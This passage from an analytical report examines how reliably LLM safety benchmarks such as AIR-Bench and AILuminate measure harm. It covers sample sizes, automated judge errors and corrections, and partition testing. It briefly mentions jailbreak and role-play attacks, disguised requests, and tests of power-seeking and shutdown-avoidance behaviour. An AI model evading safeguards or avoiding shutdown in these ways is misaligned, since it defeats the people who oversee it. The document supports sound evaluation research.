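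Ghosh and colleagues list the choice of prompts among the sources of uncertainty in the grades, along with chance variation in responses and errors by the automated judge. They consider the judge the largest source and estimate an error band only for its errors. MLCommons required suppliers to hand over the template whenever they generated prompts from a seed, so it has the information to calculate a design effect. Printing an upper bound beside each hazard grade would take almost no effort and would stop readers from taking 0.1% as a guarantee.

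### Telling two models apart

Detecting even a large difference between two models takes many prompts. Suppose one model refuses 90% of the requests in a leaf and another refuses 70%. With 18 independent prompts per model and the usual 5% threshold, the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference of this size, is about one third. Reaching 80% power would take about 62 prompts per model. If the effective sample size is only 9, the power drops to less than one fifth.

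Small failure rates are even harder to tell apart. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a rate of 1% from a rate of 0.5% with 80% power takes 3,679 prompts per model, even in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, gives this comparison 23% power.

Giving both models the same prompts helps. Some requests are harder to resist than others, and Miller recommends analysing the difference between the models on each prompt, which cancels out much of this variation. This can be done with AIR-Bench's published grades.

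Testers who compare models across hundreds of leaves can also find differences that aren't real. When two models are equally safe, a test at the 5% level will still show a difference up to one time in twenty, so about 16 of 314 leaves can show a significant difference by chance alone. Someone who looks for the most striking gap will probably pick one of these.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 314 leaves, the threshold for the *p*-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally safe) drops from 0.05 to 0.00016, which is hard to meet with such small samples. At the ordinary threshold, Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, detects a difference when one model fails 5 of 18 prompts and the other fails none. At the corrected threshold, the first model has to fail 11 for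 the test to detect a difference.

Holm's method is slightly less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest *p*-value with the Bonferroni threshold, the next smallest with the threshold for one fewer test, and so on until a *p*-value exceeds its threshold. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state of mind, applied it to a comparison in which one version had 6 safety failures in 72 cases and another had 1. The *p*-value was 0.116 before the correction and 0.579 after it, so the result is weak evidence that the versions differ.

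AIR-Bench highlights a much larger gap. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request about breaking into networks but only half of those about spear phishing (sending deceptive messages tailored to one victim). If each leaf has 18 independent prompts, the *p*-value is about 0.001. That is convincing for a comparison planned in advance, but not for one picked out from hundreds. If the three versions of each request always get the same result, the comparison is effectively 3 failures in 6 against none in 6, and the *p*-value rises to 0.18.

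For testers looking for weak spots, it makes more sense to use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the share of false alarms among the leaves they flag, and then retest those leaves with new prompts. Retesting 16 suspicious leaves with 100 new prompts each takes 1,600 prompts, compared with 31,400 for all 314 leaves.

### Pooling related categories

Testers can also get more from small cells by using the results in neighbouring ones. Analysing every leaf alone gives very uncertain estimates, while merging them all hides the differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each leaf's estimate towards the average for related leaves, and pulls harder when the leaf has little data of its own. In its simplest form,

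pooled estimate = (failures in the leaf + *w* × average rate) ÷ (prompts in the leaf + *w*)

The weight *w* is the number of prompts that the evidence from related leaves counts for. Suppose related leaves have an average failure rate of 20% and *w* is 12. A leaf with no failures in 18 prompts then gets an estimate of 8%, and a leaf with 9 failures in 18 gets 38% instead of 50%. A full hierarchical model estimates *w* from the results, and *w* is larger when related leaves have similar failure rates than when their rates vary widely.

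*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a safety trial, analysed success on five laboratory tasks both separately and with partial pooling, and chose a pooled model after comparing how well each model predicted data left out of the fit. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar structure for subject areas and their subdivisions.

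The method works badly when refusal rates differ widely between leaves under the same heading. Claude 3 Sonnet refused an average of 70% of AIR-Bench's requests about automated decisions, but over 90% of those about social scoring and less than 20% of those about housing or employment. Pulling the housing estimate towards 70% would understate a serious weakness. This can happen because a taxonomy groups leaves by subject or legal source, and a model's safeguards may not match those groups.

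Pooling also produces an estimate for a leaf with no prompts, but that estimate comes entirely from the leaf's neighbours. The leaf should still count as untested in a coverage figure.

### Failures too rare to appear in the test

A rate of 0.30% would mean 3,000 violations in a million such requests, so companies with many users also care about failures that a test of 1,000 prompts would probably miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these failures from prompts that have not yet produced one.

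Instead of marking each prompt pass or fail, Jones and colleagues use its "elicitation probability", the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses nearly every time may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers or, for a specific output, by calculating the probability the model assigns to it. Jones and colleagues then convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Extending the line through the ten scores predicts how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce the behaviour.

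One comparison used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Other tests of the approach used multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The largest extrapolations went from hundreds of prompts to hundreds of thousands.

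A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but a clean test gives no estimate of the worst prompt. The method won't work for small leaves, though, because it uses the ten highest scores, which would be more than half of an AIR-Bench leaf. The smallest test sets that Jones and colleagues used had 100 prompts. An AILuminate hazard has enough prompts, if someone pays for many answers to each one. The forecasts also depend on which ten prompts happen to score highest, and they assume that users' requests resemble the test prompts, which isn't true of an attacker who adapts to the model's answers.

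### Which requests do the bounds describe?

The simpler bounds also assume random sampling. They apply to the population that the prompts were drawn from, and safety benchmarks seldom have a well-defined one. Language models drafted AIR-Bench's prompts and people kept the ones that seemed good, so its prompts about creditworthiness are not a random sample of requests on that topic. Miller treats the larger set of questions that a benchmark samples from as hypothetical.

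Kaur shows that a chatbot could pass every prompt a benchmark's writers would ever think of and still fail on most of what users ask, if users ask for different things. Without an argument linking benchmark prompts to real ones, a perfect score places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This gap is partly by design, since most people don't ask for anything harmful. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

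The 15% bound for a clean AIR-Bench leaf therefore applies only to requests that the same language models and editors might have written. A company that wants a bound for its own users would have to sample their conversations at random, which works only for kinds of request common enough to appear in the sample.

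## Is the automated judge equally accurate in every category?

The automated judge's accuracy varies a good deal between categories. Judges are fairly good at recognising violence and much less reliable on professional advice and private information. Confidence intervals account for chance in the selection of test prompts, but they don't account for the judge's errors. Most responses in a typical test are acceptable, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them can more than triple a category's measured violation rate.

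### How a judge reaches a verdict

Some judges are guard models, language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. Llama Guard reads a list of hazards along with the text, then returns "safe" or "unsafe" and names the hazards it found. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard model that answers one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether a response promotes violence. The model gives the words "yes" and "no" a score each, *z*(yes) and *z*(no), and a formula turns these into a number between 0 and 1:

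*s* = e^*z*(yes) ÷ (e^*z*(yes) + e^*z*(no))

Anything above 0.5 counts as a "yes". An operator can add a category by writing a new question, without retraining the model.

Other judges, like the one AIR-Bench uses, are general-purpose chat models with written instructions. Developers also combine several judges, because single judges often disagree. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on conversations about images, and the models frequently reached different verdicts on the same response. The researchers sorted the 12 possible combinations of verdicts into five levels, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe, rather than taking a majority vote, which would have hidden the doubtful cases.

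### What an overall agreement score hides

AIR-Bench has separate judging instructions for each of its 314 leaf categories. Its makers wrote three examples by hand and had GPT-4o draft instructions for the other categories, then reviewed the drafts and edited some of them. GPT-4o also grades the responses, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 0 for detailed help.

Five of AIR-Bench's developers then graded a sample of responses using the same general rules. Kappa between their grades and the judge's was 0.86. AIR-Bench contrasts this with a kappa of 0.69 from an earlier study, whose judge used one prompt for every category. Tailored instructions may well explain the improvement, but the earlier figure seems to come from different prompts and responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

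The sample had five prompts from each of the 16 level-2 groups, or 78 after two duplicates were removed. Each of 22 models answered every prompt, giving 1,716 responses. The 78 prompts could cover at most 78 of the 314 leaves, so at least 236 leaves had no human check. Privacy, which has 72 leaves, had at most five prompts in the sample.

Even within the sampled leaves, a kappa of 0.86 is compatible with serious failures in a few of them. If chance would have produced agreement on half the responses, 0.86 corresponds to 93% agreement, with about 120 disputed grades. These could be spread evenly across the sample, or they could be concentrated in five or six leaves where every response is disputed. A table of agreement for the 16 groups would have helped to distinguish these cases, though each group's figure would have rested on only about 110 responses.

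### Accuracy by category

Cruz Filho and colleagues published results for each category when they trained their small classifiers. They tested these and two versions of Llama Guard 3 on AILuminate's public prompts, sorted into their seven categories. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a judge's flags that are right) with recall (the share of a category's prompts that it finds):

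F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Category | Test prompts | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 3 (1B) | DistilBERT classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
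| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

All three models are weakest in the same categories. Because the models differ greatly in size, Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the category definitions are the problem. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the small classifiers were trained on labels from the larger Llama Guard and would have learned its mistakes. The paper's advice category is also broader than AILuminate's. The scores are for prompts rather than responses, and they drop when a judge names the wrong category, a mistake that wouldn't affect a violation rate.

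The accuracy of other judges also varied widely by category. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), language models agreed with human raters on 62% to 71% of safety comparisons overall. The best model reached 78% on child sexual abuse material, but none reached 60% on self-harm. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models on 18 risk categories from the legal domain. The larger Llama Guard 3 caught 56% of violations on average, but its rate ranged from 80% in four categories to zero in one. Some of these categories seem to have only a few examples, so chance probably accounts for part of the spread.

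The most relevant evidence for AIR-Bench is from Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They took 50 AIR-Bench prompts about automated decisions and regulated advice, and 39 about more obvious harms such as violence and crime. They added variants with different names and places, had GPT-4o Mini answer every prompt, and asked six language models to judge the answers. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two judges, with the plain percentage of agreement in brackets.

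| Question for the judges | Automated decisions and regulated advice | Violence and other obvious harms |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Does it include a warning? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |

The six judges agreed no more than chance would predict on whether advice and automated decisions were safe. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the others marked most of them safe. A benchmark's result in this area could therefore depend almost entirely on which judge its makers picked.

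These judges had general instructions. AIR-Bench's tailored instructions state what counts as a failure, which may settle many of the disagreements. But both categories belong to the same level-2 group, so AIR-Bench's human check included at most five prompts from the two combined.

### Are the human labels right?

Accuracy is measured against human labels, some of which are wrong or debatable. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a notable portion of its guard model's apparent false alarms were on text that arguably deserved a flag. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compared the majority verdict of five automated judges with that of three people on 500 responses. Of the 39 disagreements about whether a response was harmful, about 62% concerned borderline severity, 26% depended on cultural context, and only 13% were plain errors by the judges.

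The rules themselves can be hard to apply. *CourtGuard* (2026) lists human labels that it considers wrong under MLCommons' definitions. One is a "safe" label on a made-up news report claiming that a prominent member of the US Congress had taken bribes and bought illegal weapons. *CourtGuard* relabels the report as defamation of a real person. But the passage it quotes names nobody, so the original label is defensible.

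### Why some categories are harder

An automated judge can often tell from the response alone that it contains instructions for making a weapon. For defamation, privacy and intellectual property, the judge also needs outside facts. For example, a false accusation can look much like an accurate summary of a court case.

AILuminate's privacy rules allow publicly available information about an individual and prohibit sensitive, non-public information that could put someone at risk. An automated judge can't determine from the text alone whether a street address beside a name is private, public or invented.

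Language models have difficulty noticing that something is missing, so specialised advice can be hard to judge even though AILuminate's judge has to look only for a disclaimer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read through one judge's verdicts and found that it often failed to notice missing warnings in answers about credit scores, visas and hiring, even though its instructions included checking for them. It passed one English answer that had no warning but failed the Hindi translation for lacking one.

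Judging responses about self-harm can require clinical knowledge. MLCommons commissioned a Stanford psychiatry group to label these responses because ordinary annotators may miss some unacceptable ones. This may explain why models scored fairly well on self-harm when they only had to recognise prompts about it, but poorly when they had to assess responses.

### What false alarms do to a violation rate

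AILuminate's judge is an ensemble of fine-tuned guard models and prompted general models. MLCommons keeps its exact make-up secret so that nobody can use it as a filter to get a perfect score. To train it, two contractors had three people label each response in a sample, with the majority deciding the label.

MLCommons also adjusted each component's verdicts using a threshold based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the component is:

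*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the component gives to each verdict, "safe" and "unsafe". Entropy is highest when both have a probability of 50% and close to zero when one has 99%. Moving the threshold to miss fewer violations causes more false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues chose to miss as few violations as possible and accepted a high false-unsafe rate. They reasoned that violations by modern chatbots are rare, so the judge must not overlook them.

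That is a sensible choice for a filter that protects users, but a poor one for measuring a rate. Sensitivity is the share of violations that the judge catches, or 1 minus its false-safe rate. Specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes, or 1 minus its false-unsafe rate. The judge then reports

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a chatbot violates the rules in 2% of 1,000 responses and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9:

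| Specificity | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18 | 2 | 49 | 6.7% |
| 0.99 | 18 | 2 | 10 | 2.8% |
| 0.999 | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1.9% |

With a specificity of 0.95, almost three quarters of the reported violations are false alarms. Raising specificity to 0.99 would change the result far more than catching the two missed violations. If the judge's specificity is 0.95 for one hazard and 0.99 for another, a chatbot that is equally safe on both will have more than twice the reported violation rate on the first, and its developers could spend months trying to fix a difference caused by the judge's errors.

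### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for automated judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a set of human-labelled responses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. For the 6.7% in the table, the correction gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.95 − 1), which is 2%.

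The corrected rate is sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the true specificity were 0.94, an observed rate of 6.7% would mean a true rate of 0.8%, and if it were 0.96, the true rate would be 3.1%. Estimating a specificity of about 0.95 to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 human-labelled acceptable responses. Doing this separately for 12 hazards would take almost 22,000, more than the 12,000 responses in an official AILuminate test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable for weak judges because its denominator approaches zero.

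Error rates measured on one set of responses can also be useless for another. MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, released in October 2026, provides a striking example. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report that its judge passed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of acceptable ones. The observed violation rate under attack was 18.65%. Putting these figures into the formula gives

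(0.1865 + 0.621 − 1) ÷ (0.836 + 0.621 − 1) = −42%

A violation rate can't be negative. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of acceptable responses in the benchmark, even a perfectly safe system would have had an observed violation rate of 37.9%. The human-labelled responses must have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals. They came from only 15 original prompts, so they also can't give a reliable error rate for each of the benchmark's 11 hazards. A single reviewer labelled most of them.

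The benchmark's results without attacks suggest how much the false-unsafe rate can vary. Eight systems each answered 24 plain prompts per hazard, giving 192 responses for each hazard. For violent crimes, the published rate of 1.56% means the judge flagged 3 of them. At a false-unsafe rate of 37.9%, it would have flagged about 70. For sexual content it flagged 39, and nobody can tell from the published figures how many of those were real violations.

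The correction is also unreliable when the observed rate is zero. If specificity is 1, the formula then gives an estimated true rate of zero, whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge used to check AI agents that handle transactions. The judge reported no failures in a batch, although it could detect only about a fifth of known failure patterns. Only human checks of the responses can reveal what such a judge has missed.

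### Does the bias cancel out?

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their judge probably reports too many violations. They argue that the effect on grades is substantially reduced because the same bias affects the reference system, and most grades depend on the ratio of the tested system's violation rate to the reference system's.

Dividing a system's violation rate by a reference system's rate corrects for violations the judge misses. If a judge catches 90% of violations and raises no false alarms, both rates shrink by a tenth and the ratio stays the same. False alarms pull the ratio towards 1 because they add nearly the same amount to both rates. The table assumes a reference system with a true rate of 4% and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, so the reference system's observed rate is 8.4%.

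| True rate of the system under test | Observed rate | True ratio | Observed ratio | Grade deserved | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0 | 0.60 | Excellent | Good |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.25 | 0.70 | Very Good | Good |
| 4% | 8.4% | 1 | 1 | Good | Good |
| 8% | 11.8% | 2 | 1.40 | Fair | Good |
| 12% | 15.2% | 3 | 1.81 | Poor | Fair |

With this judge, the systems stay in the right order, but four of the five get the same grade, and even a flawless system misses the top two grades. Excellent requires an observed rate of at most 0.1%, so a flawless system can earn it only if the judge raises no more than one false alarm per 1,000 responses. These error rates are invented, and AILuminate's judge may do much better on ordinary prompts. But MLCommons deliberately accepted more false alarms, which don't cancel out, to avoid missed violations, which do.

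Even the ranking of the systems is reliable only if the judge makes the same errors on each of them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite earlier work in which apologetic or wordy phrasing changed judges' verdicts, so a chatbot that apologises more than the reference system could get a different grade for the same content. Maple and colleagues concede that errors may differ between systems and hazards, and may not cancel uniformly. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), four ways of scoring the same responses agreed with a kappa of only 0.56, but the trends were generally consistent when averaged over many responses. Individual judges were still more sensitive to some kinds of harm than to others, which is a problem for anyone who relies on grades for single hazards.

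A practical remedy would be for people to read every response the judge flags. If the judge flags 6.7% of responses, that is about 800 of AILuminate's 12,000. Careful reviewers would remove nearly all the false alarms, so most of the remaining errors would be violations the judge missed. Those would have little effect on the ratio of the two systems' violation rates if the judge misses the same share for both.

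### Violations under the wrong hazard

AILuminate counts every violation under the hazard its prompt was written for, and its annotators don't have to say which rules a response breaks. Ghosh and colleagues point out that one response can break several. For example, a response that endorses violent crime against a particular race breaks the rules on both hate and violent crimes, but counts only towards the prompt's hazard.

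Grouping responses by the category of the prompt can hide a judge's weakness in a category. Suppose prompts about defamation produce 20 violating responses, of which 12 explain how to commit fraud and 8 defame someone. If the judge catches 11 of the fraud responses and 2 of the defamatory ones, its sensitivity is 65% for the defamation category as a whole but only 25% for the responses that defame someone.

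Asking the judge only about the prompt's hazard would create a different problem. *Shieldstral*'s test set includes a text about kidnapping and a question about physical violence, to which the correct answer is "no". A benchmark that asked only that question would pass a response that helped with a kidnapping. AIR-Bench may have a similar gap, since its judge gives the full score of 1 for refusing the requested task, so a chatbot that refused to assess a loan application but insulted the applicant's religion could still score 1.

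Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a future version could identify which hazard each response actually violates. The judge would then have to name the hazard as well as detect the violation, which is harder. The larger Llama Guard 3 flagged 74% of the harmful prompts in Cruz Filho and colleagues' full test set as unsafe in some way, but its average F1 score for naming the right category ranged from 0.55 to 0.59 across the three groups of harmful prompts. Cruz Filho and colleagues' training data would also be of little use for responses that violate several rules, because only 13 of the 25,997 unsafe prompts in its main part had more than one label.

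## If every category has been tested, has the failure space been tested?

Even a benchmark with a perfect judge and plenty of prompts in every category would test only a tiny part of a system's failure space, meaning all the inputs and conditions of use under which the system could fail. How much the untested part matters depends on how well each category's prompts represent the prompts the benchmark leaves out.

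Software engineers have argued over the same problem since the late 1970s. Most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers often divide the inputs into classes and try a few from each, which they call partition testing. This can be much better or much worse than picking inputs at random, and the tests can cover every class in either case.

### How software testers draw the boundaries

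*The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) describes a systematic way to divide a program's inputs. The tester reads the program's specification, lists the properties of the input and its surroundings that could affect what the program does, and divides each property into a few choices. Each test combines choices from different properties.

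For a program that sorts lists, one property is the length of the list, and the choices might be 0, 1, 2 to 100, and more than 100. Lengths of 0 and 1 get their own classes because programmers often make mistakes there. The tester puts 2 to 100 in one class because they believe any length in that range is about as good a test as any other. A tester who knew that the program reserved memory in blocks of 256 might add classes for lengths below, at and above 256. Testers set the boundaries where they have some reason to think the program's behaviour could change.

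The boundaries in harm taxonomies have a different basis. AIR-Bench took its categories from laws and company policies, and SORRY-Bench started from the categories of earlier datasets. The distinction between fraud and defamation, for example, isn't based on a difference in how chatbots behave. Developers train their models partly to follow written policies, so behaviour may change at some of these boundaries, but each one needs checking.

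Topic is also only one property of a chatbot prompt. Others include its language, style, supposed author and place in a conversation. Ostrand and Balcer's main example is a simple command that finds a piece of text in a file. It has seven properties, such as whether the text is in quotation marks, and 1,944 combinations of choices before the tester rules out the impossible ones. They warn that covering all of a program's functions is not enough, because testers also have to aim at its most vulnerable parts.

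### The chance of finding a failure

Let θ be the share of all inputs on which a program fails. If testers pick *n* inputs independently and at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

Suppose they divide the inputs into cells instead and run *n*ᵢ random tests in cell *i*, where a share θᵢ of the inputs fail. The chance is then

1 − ∏ (1 − θᵢ)^*n*ᵢ

The symbol ∏ means the product of the terms for all the cells. The formulas assume that no input belongs to two cells. They also work for a chatbot whose answers to the same prompt vary, if θ is the average chance of failure instead of the share of failing inputs.

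A hypothetical program has 100 possible inputs, 8 of which fail, and its testers can run only two tests. When they divide the inputs into two cells, they run one test in each.

| Size of the cells | Where the 8 failures are | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No division | Anywhere | 15.4% |
| 50 and 50 | Four in each cell | 15.4% |
| 50 and 50 | All in one cell | 16.0% |
| 1 and 99 | All in the larger cell | 8.1% |
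| 8 and 92 | They fill the smaller cell | 100% |

All four divided test sets cover every cell with at least one test, but their chances of finding a failure range from 8% to 100%. With cells of 1 and 99, the testers waste half their tests on a single harmless input. With cells of 8 and 92, they are certain to find a failure, but only someone who already knew which inputs failed could have divided the inputs that way. Dividing the inputs helps when failures are concentrated in a cell that gets enough of the tests.

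Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, found that partition testing is never worse than random testing when all cells are the same size and have the same number of tests. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, review a more general rule that the number of tests in each cell should be proportional to the cell's size.

Proportional testing is never more likely than random testing to miss every failure. With proportional testing, the chance of missing every failure is the geometric mean of the cells' pass rates, weighted by size, raised to the power *n*. With random testing, it is the weighted arithmetic mean of the same pass rates, raised to the same power. The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only when every cell has the same pass rate. Two of the three authors had also proved that no other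 way of allocating tests does at least as well as random testing for every program.

Safety benchmarks generally give every category the same number of prompts, such as AILuminate's 1,000 per hazard. That is proportional only if the categories are equally large, and nobody knows how large a harm category is, because there is no finite list of requests about defamation, for example, to count. A category's size could instead mean its share of what users ask, but Chen and colleagues point out that developers of a new product often don't know how people will use it, that usage changes, and that different users want different things. A balanced benchmark is therefore not guaranteed, in general, to find failures more readily than an equally large random sample of requests.

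Testers who can estimate the cells' sizes but know nothing about the failures can put one test in every cell, then give each further test to the cell with the fewest tests for its size. For cells of 100, 300 and 600 inputs and a budget of ten tests, this gives 1, 3 and 6 tests. Chen and colleagues describe this as conservative, since it protects against the worst case. Testers with good evidence about where failures are may do better by concentrating their tests there.

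### How much dividing helps

In 1984, Duran and Ntafos simulated random and partition testing under assumptions that seemed to favour partition testing. They created programs with 25 or 50 classes of input and ran one partition test in each class. Each class had a 2% chance of being one where almost every input failed. In the other classes, less than 5% of inputs failed. Partition testing was only slightly better. With 25 classes, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partitioned ones.

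In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) found this result so counterintuitive that they tried to overturn it. They varied the number of classes, the number of tests per class and the range of failure rates, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Making the classes more uniform, so that nearly all or nearly none of the inputs in each class failed, helped partition testing less than they had expected.

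The gap between partition and random testing widened in one series of simulations, where Hamlet and Taylor made random inputs less likely to fall into the classes with high failure rates. In the most lopsided result they reported, partition testing found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%. They concluded that partition testing's advantage comes only from testing more heavily where failures can occur.

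Testing neglected areas more heavily can also make testing less effective. Another simulation had 24 hidden classes, in which most inputs usually worked. When each class had at least a 1% chance that all its inputs would fail, partition testing was clearly better at low overall failure rates. When that chance fell to 0.1%, random testing was significantly better, presumably because most of the partition tests went to classes with no failures.

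Hamlet and Taylor therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which adds tests for the parts of a program most likely to be faulty. Their list includes code by the least experienced programmer, code that has failed before, and code that one of its designers feels uneasy about. For a chatbot, the equivalents might be a language with little safety training, or a kind of request that got past an earlier version.

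These were simulations, and Hamlet and Taylor said that empirical studies would have to validate their assumptions. Chen and colleagues report one such study, in which researchers planted errors in published programs. Dividing the inputs into equal parts and running one test in each improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at best. The gain is worthwhile if dividing the inputs takes almost no effort, but a harm taxonomy can take months of work.

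### Do harm topics gather failures together?

For a chatbot, the answer depends on why it fails. In an invented example, a chatbot's users send requests that fall equally into ten topics. In every topic, one request in 50 uses some disguise, such as a fictional setting. Testers with 20 prompts could pick them all at random, use two per topic, use ten disguised and ten plain, or use one disguised and one plain prompt per topic. The table gives each method's chance of finding at least one failure.

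| What goes wrong | Random | By topic | By style | By both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of disguised requests fail, whatever the topic | 18% | 18% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| One topic fails 10% of the time, in either style | 18% | 19% | 18% | 19% |
| Disguised requests about one topic always fail | 4% | 4% | 65% | 100% |

Dividing by topic hardly helps, even when the weakness belongs to a single topic. Random testing would put two of the 20 prompts in that topic on average, and dividing by topic only guarantees those two. Dividing by style puts ten prompts in the rare style, where random testing would put fewer than one. Hamlet and Taylor described this effect, which comes from oversampling something rare.

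The best argument for a harm taxonomy is that some harm topics are rarer than others. Suppose one in 100,000 user requests is about nerve gas, and a chatbot wrongly helps with half of those. A random sample of 12,000 requests would have only about a 6% chance of including such a failure, while a benchmark with 1,000 prompts about nerve gas would produce hundreds of failures. Even deliberate attackers can leave rare topics almost untested, as Anthropic's crowdworkers seldom tried some serious subjects when they could choose their own.

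Some failures do follow topics closely. Claude 3 Sonnet's very different refusal rates for social scoring and housing are one example. One way to measure how much a category matters is to divide the variance of failure rates between categories by the total variance of the individual results:

ρ = variance of the θᵢ ÷ [θ(1 − θ)]

The correlation between rewordings of a prompt has an analogue, ρ, for prompts in the same category. For two categories of equal size, ρ is about 0.5 if the chatbot refuses 90% of prompts in one and 20% in the other, so knowing a prompt's category helps a lot in predicting the response. If the failure rates are 5% and 15%, ρ is below 0.03, so knowing the category helps very little in predicting whether a particular prompt will fail, even though failures are three times as common in the second category.

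A chatbot's failures probably depend most on topic when its developer never decided that it should refuse a certain subject. Failures caused by disguised or persistent requests are more likely to occur across many topics.

### What can vary inside a category

Prompts about the same harm can differ in many ways that affect the result. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models applied more negative stereotypes to speakers of African American English than to speakers of Standard American English, and assigned them less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments. A benchmark could have thousands of prompts about racial discrimination and miss this bias if all of them were in standard English. Most red-teaming datasets rely on English, so differences between languages are even easier to miss.

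Results also depend on wording and persona. In Feffer and colleagues' simulations, success rates for the same kind of harm changed with how precisely the instructions named it. Anthropic's crowdworkers missed a class of role-play attacks even though they had covered many of the subjects that role-play could be applied to. There is less evidence about conversation length, partly because few people test it.

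None of these findings shows how much of the variation in failures lies within topics rather than between them. Benchmark makers could estimate this by giving each topic the same mix of languages, styles and conversation lengths, then calculating ρ for topic and for each of the other properties. A property with a high ρ would be a good choice for the grid's rows or columns. Topic might well have a high ρ, but benchmark makers currently use it mostly by convention.

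AILuminate tests each hazard with two user personas, but neither is an expert who adapts to the system's answers. Ghosh and colleagues note that testing single exchanges also misses hazards that emerge over a long dialogue, risks that depend on earlier context, and the cumulative effects of repeated use. The benchmark treats all regions alike, although they acknowledge that future versions will need to reflect cultural differences.

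If a cell has no tests, *n*ᵢ is zero in the detection formula and the cell's term is (1 − θᵢ)⁰, which equals 1 whatever the failure rate. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts about violent crimes, but they cannot find a failure that appears only in the tenth message of a conversation. The hazard still counts as fully covered because the grid has no column for conversation length.

The formula assumes independent tests, which is a further problem when an attacker adapts. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Someone trying wordings at random would need almost 7,000 attempts for an even chance of success. An attacker who learns from each answer could need far fewer, and the failure rate is not enough to calculate how many.

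Software testers ran into the same limitation and built tools that learn from earlier tests. One tool, Randoop, extends sequences of instructions that worked and avoids building on invalid ones. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) explain in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that part of the reason for this approach was that independent random tests performed poorly. A benchmark with a fixed list of prompts can make comparisons fair by giving every system the same test, but it cannot search for the weaknesses of a particular system. MLCommons' later jailbreak benchmark partly fills this gap by adding attacks to the same hazards.

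### Does higher coverage mean that tests find more faults?

Programmers measure code coverage, the share of a program that runs during testing. Its usefulness is easier to study than that of a harm taxonomy, because researchers can plant faults in a program and count how many the tests find.

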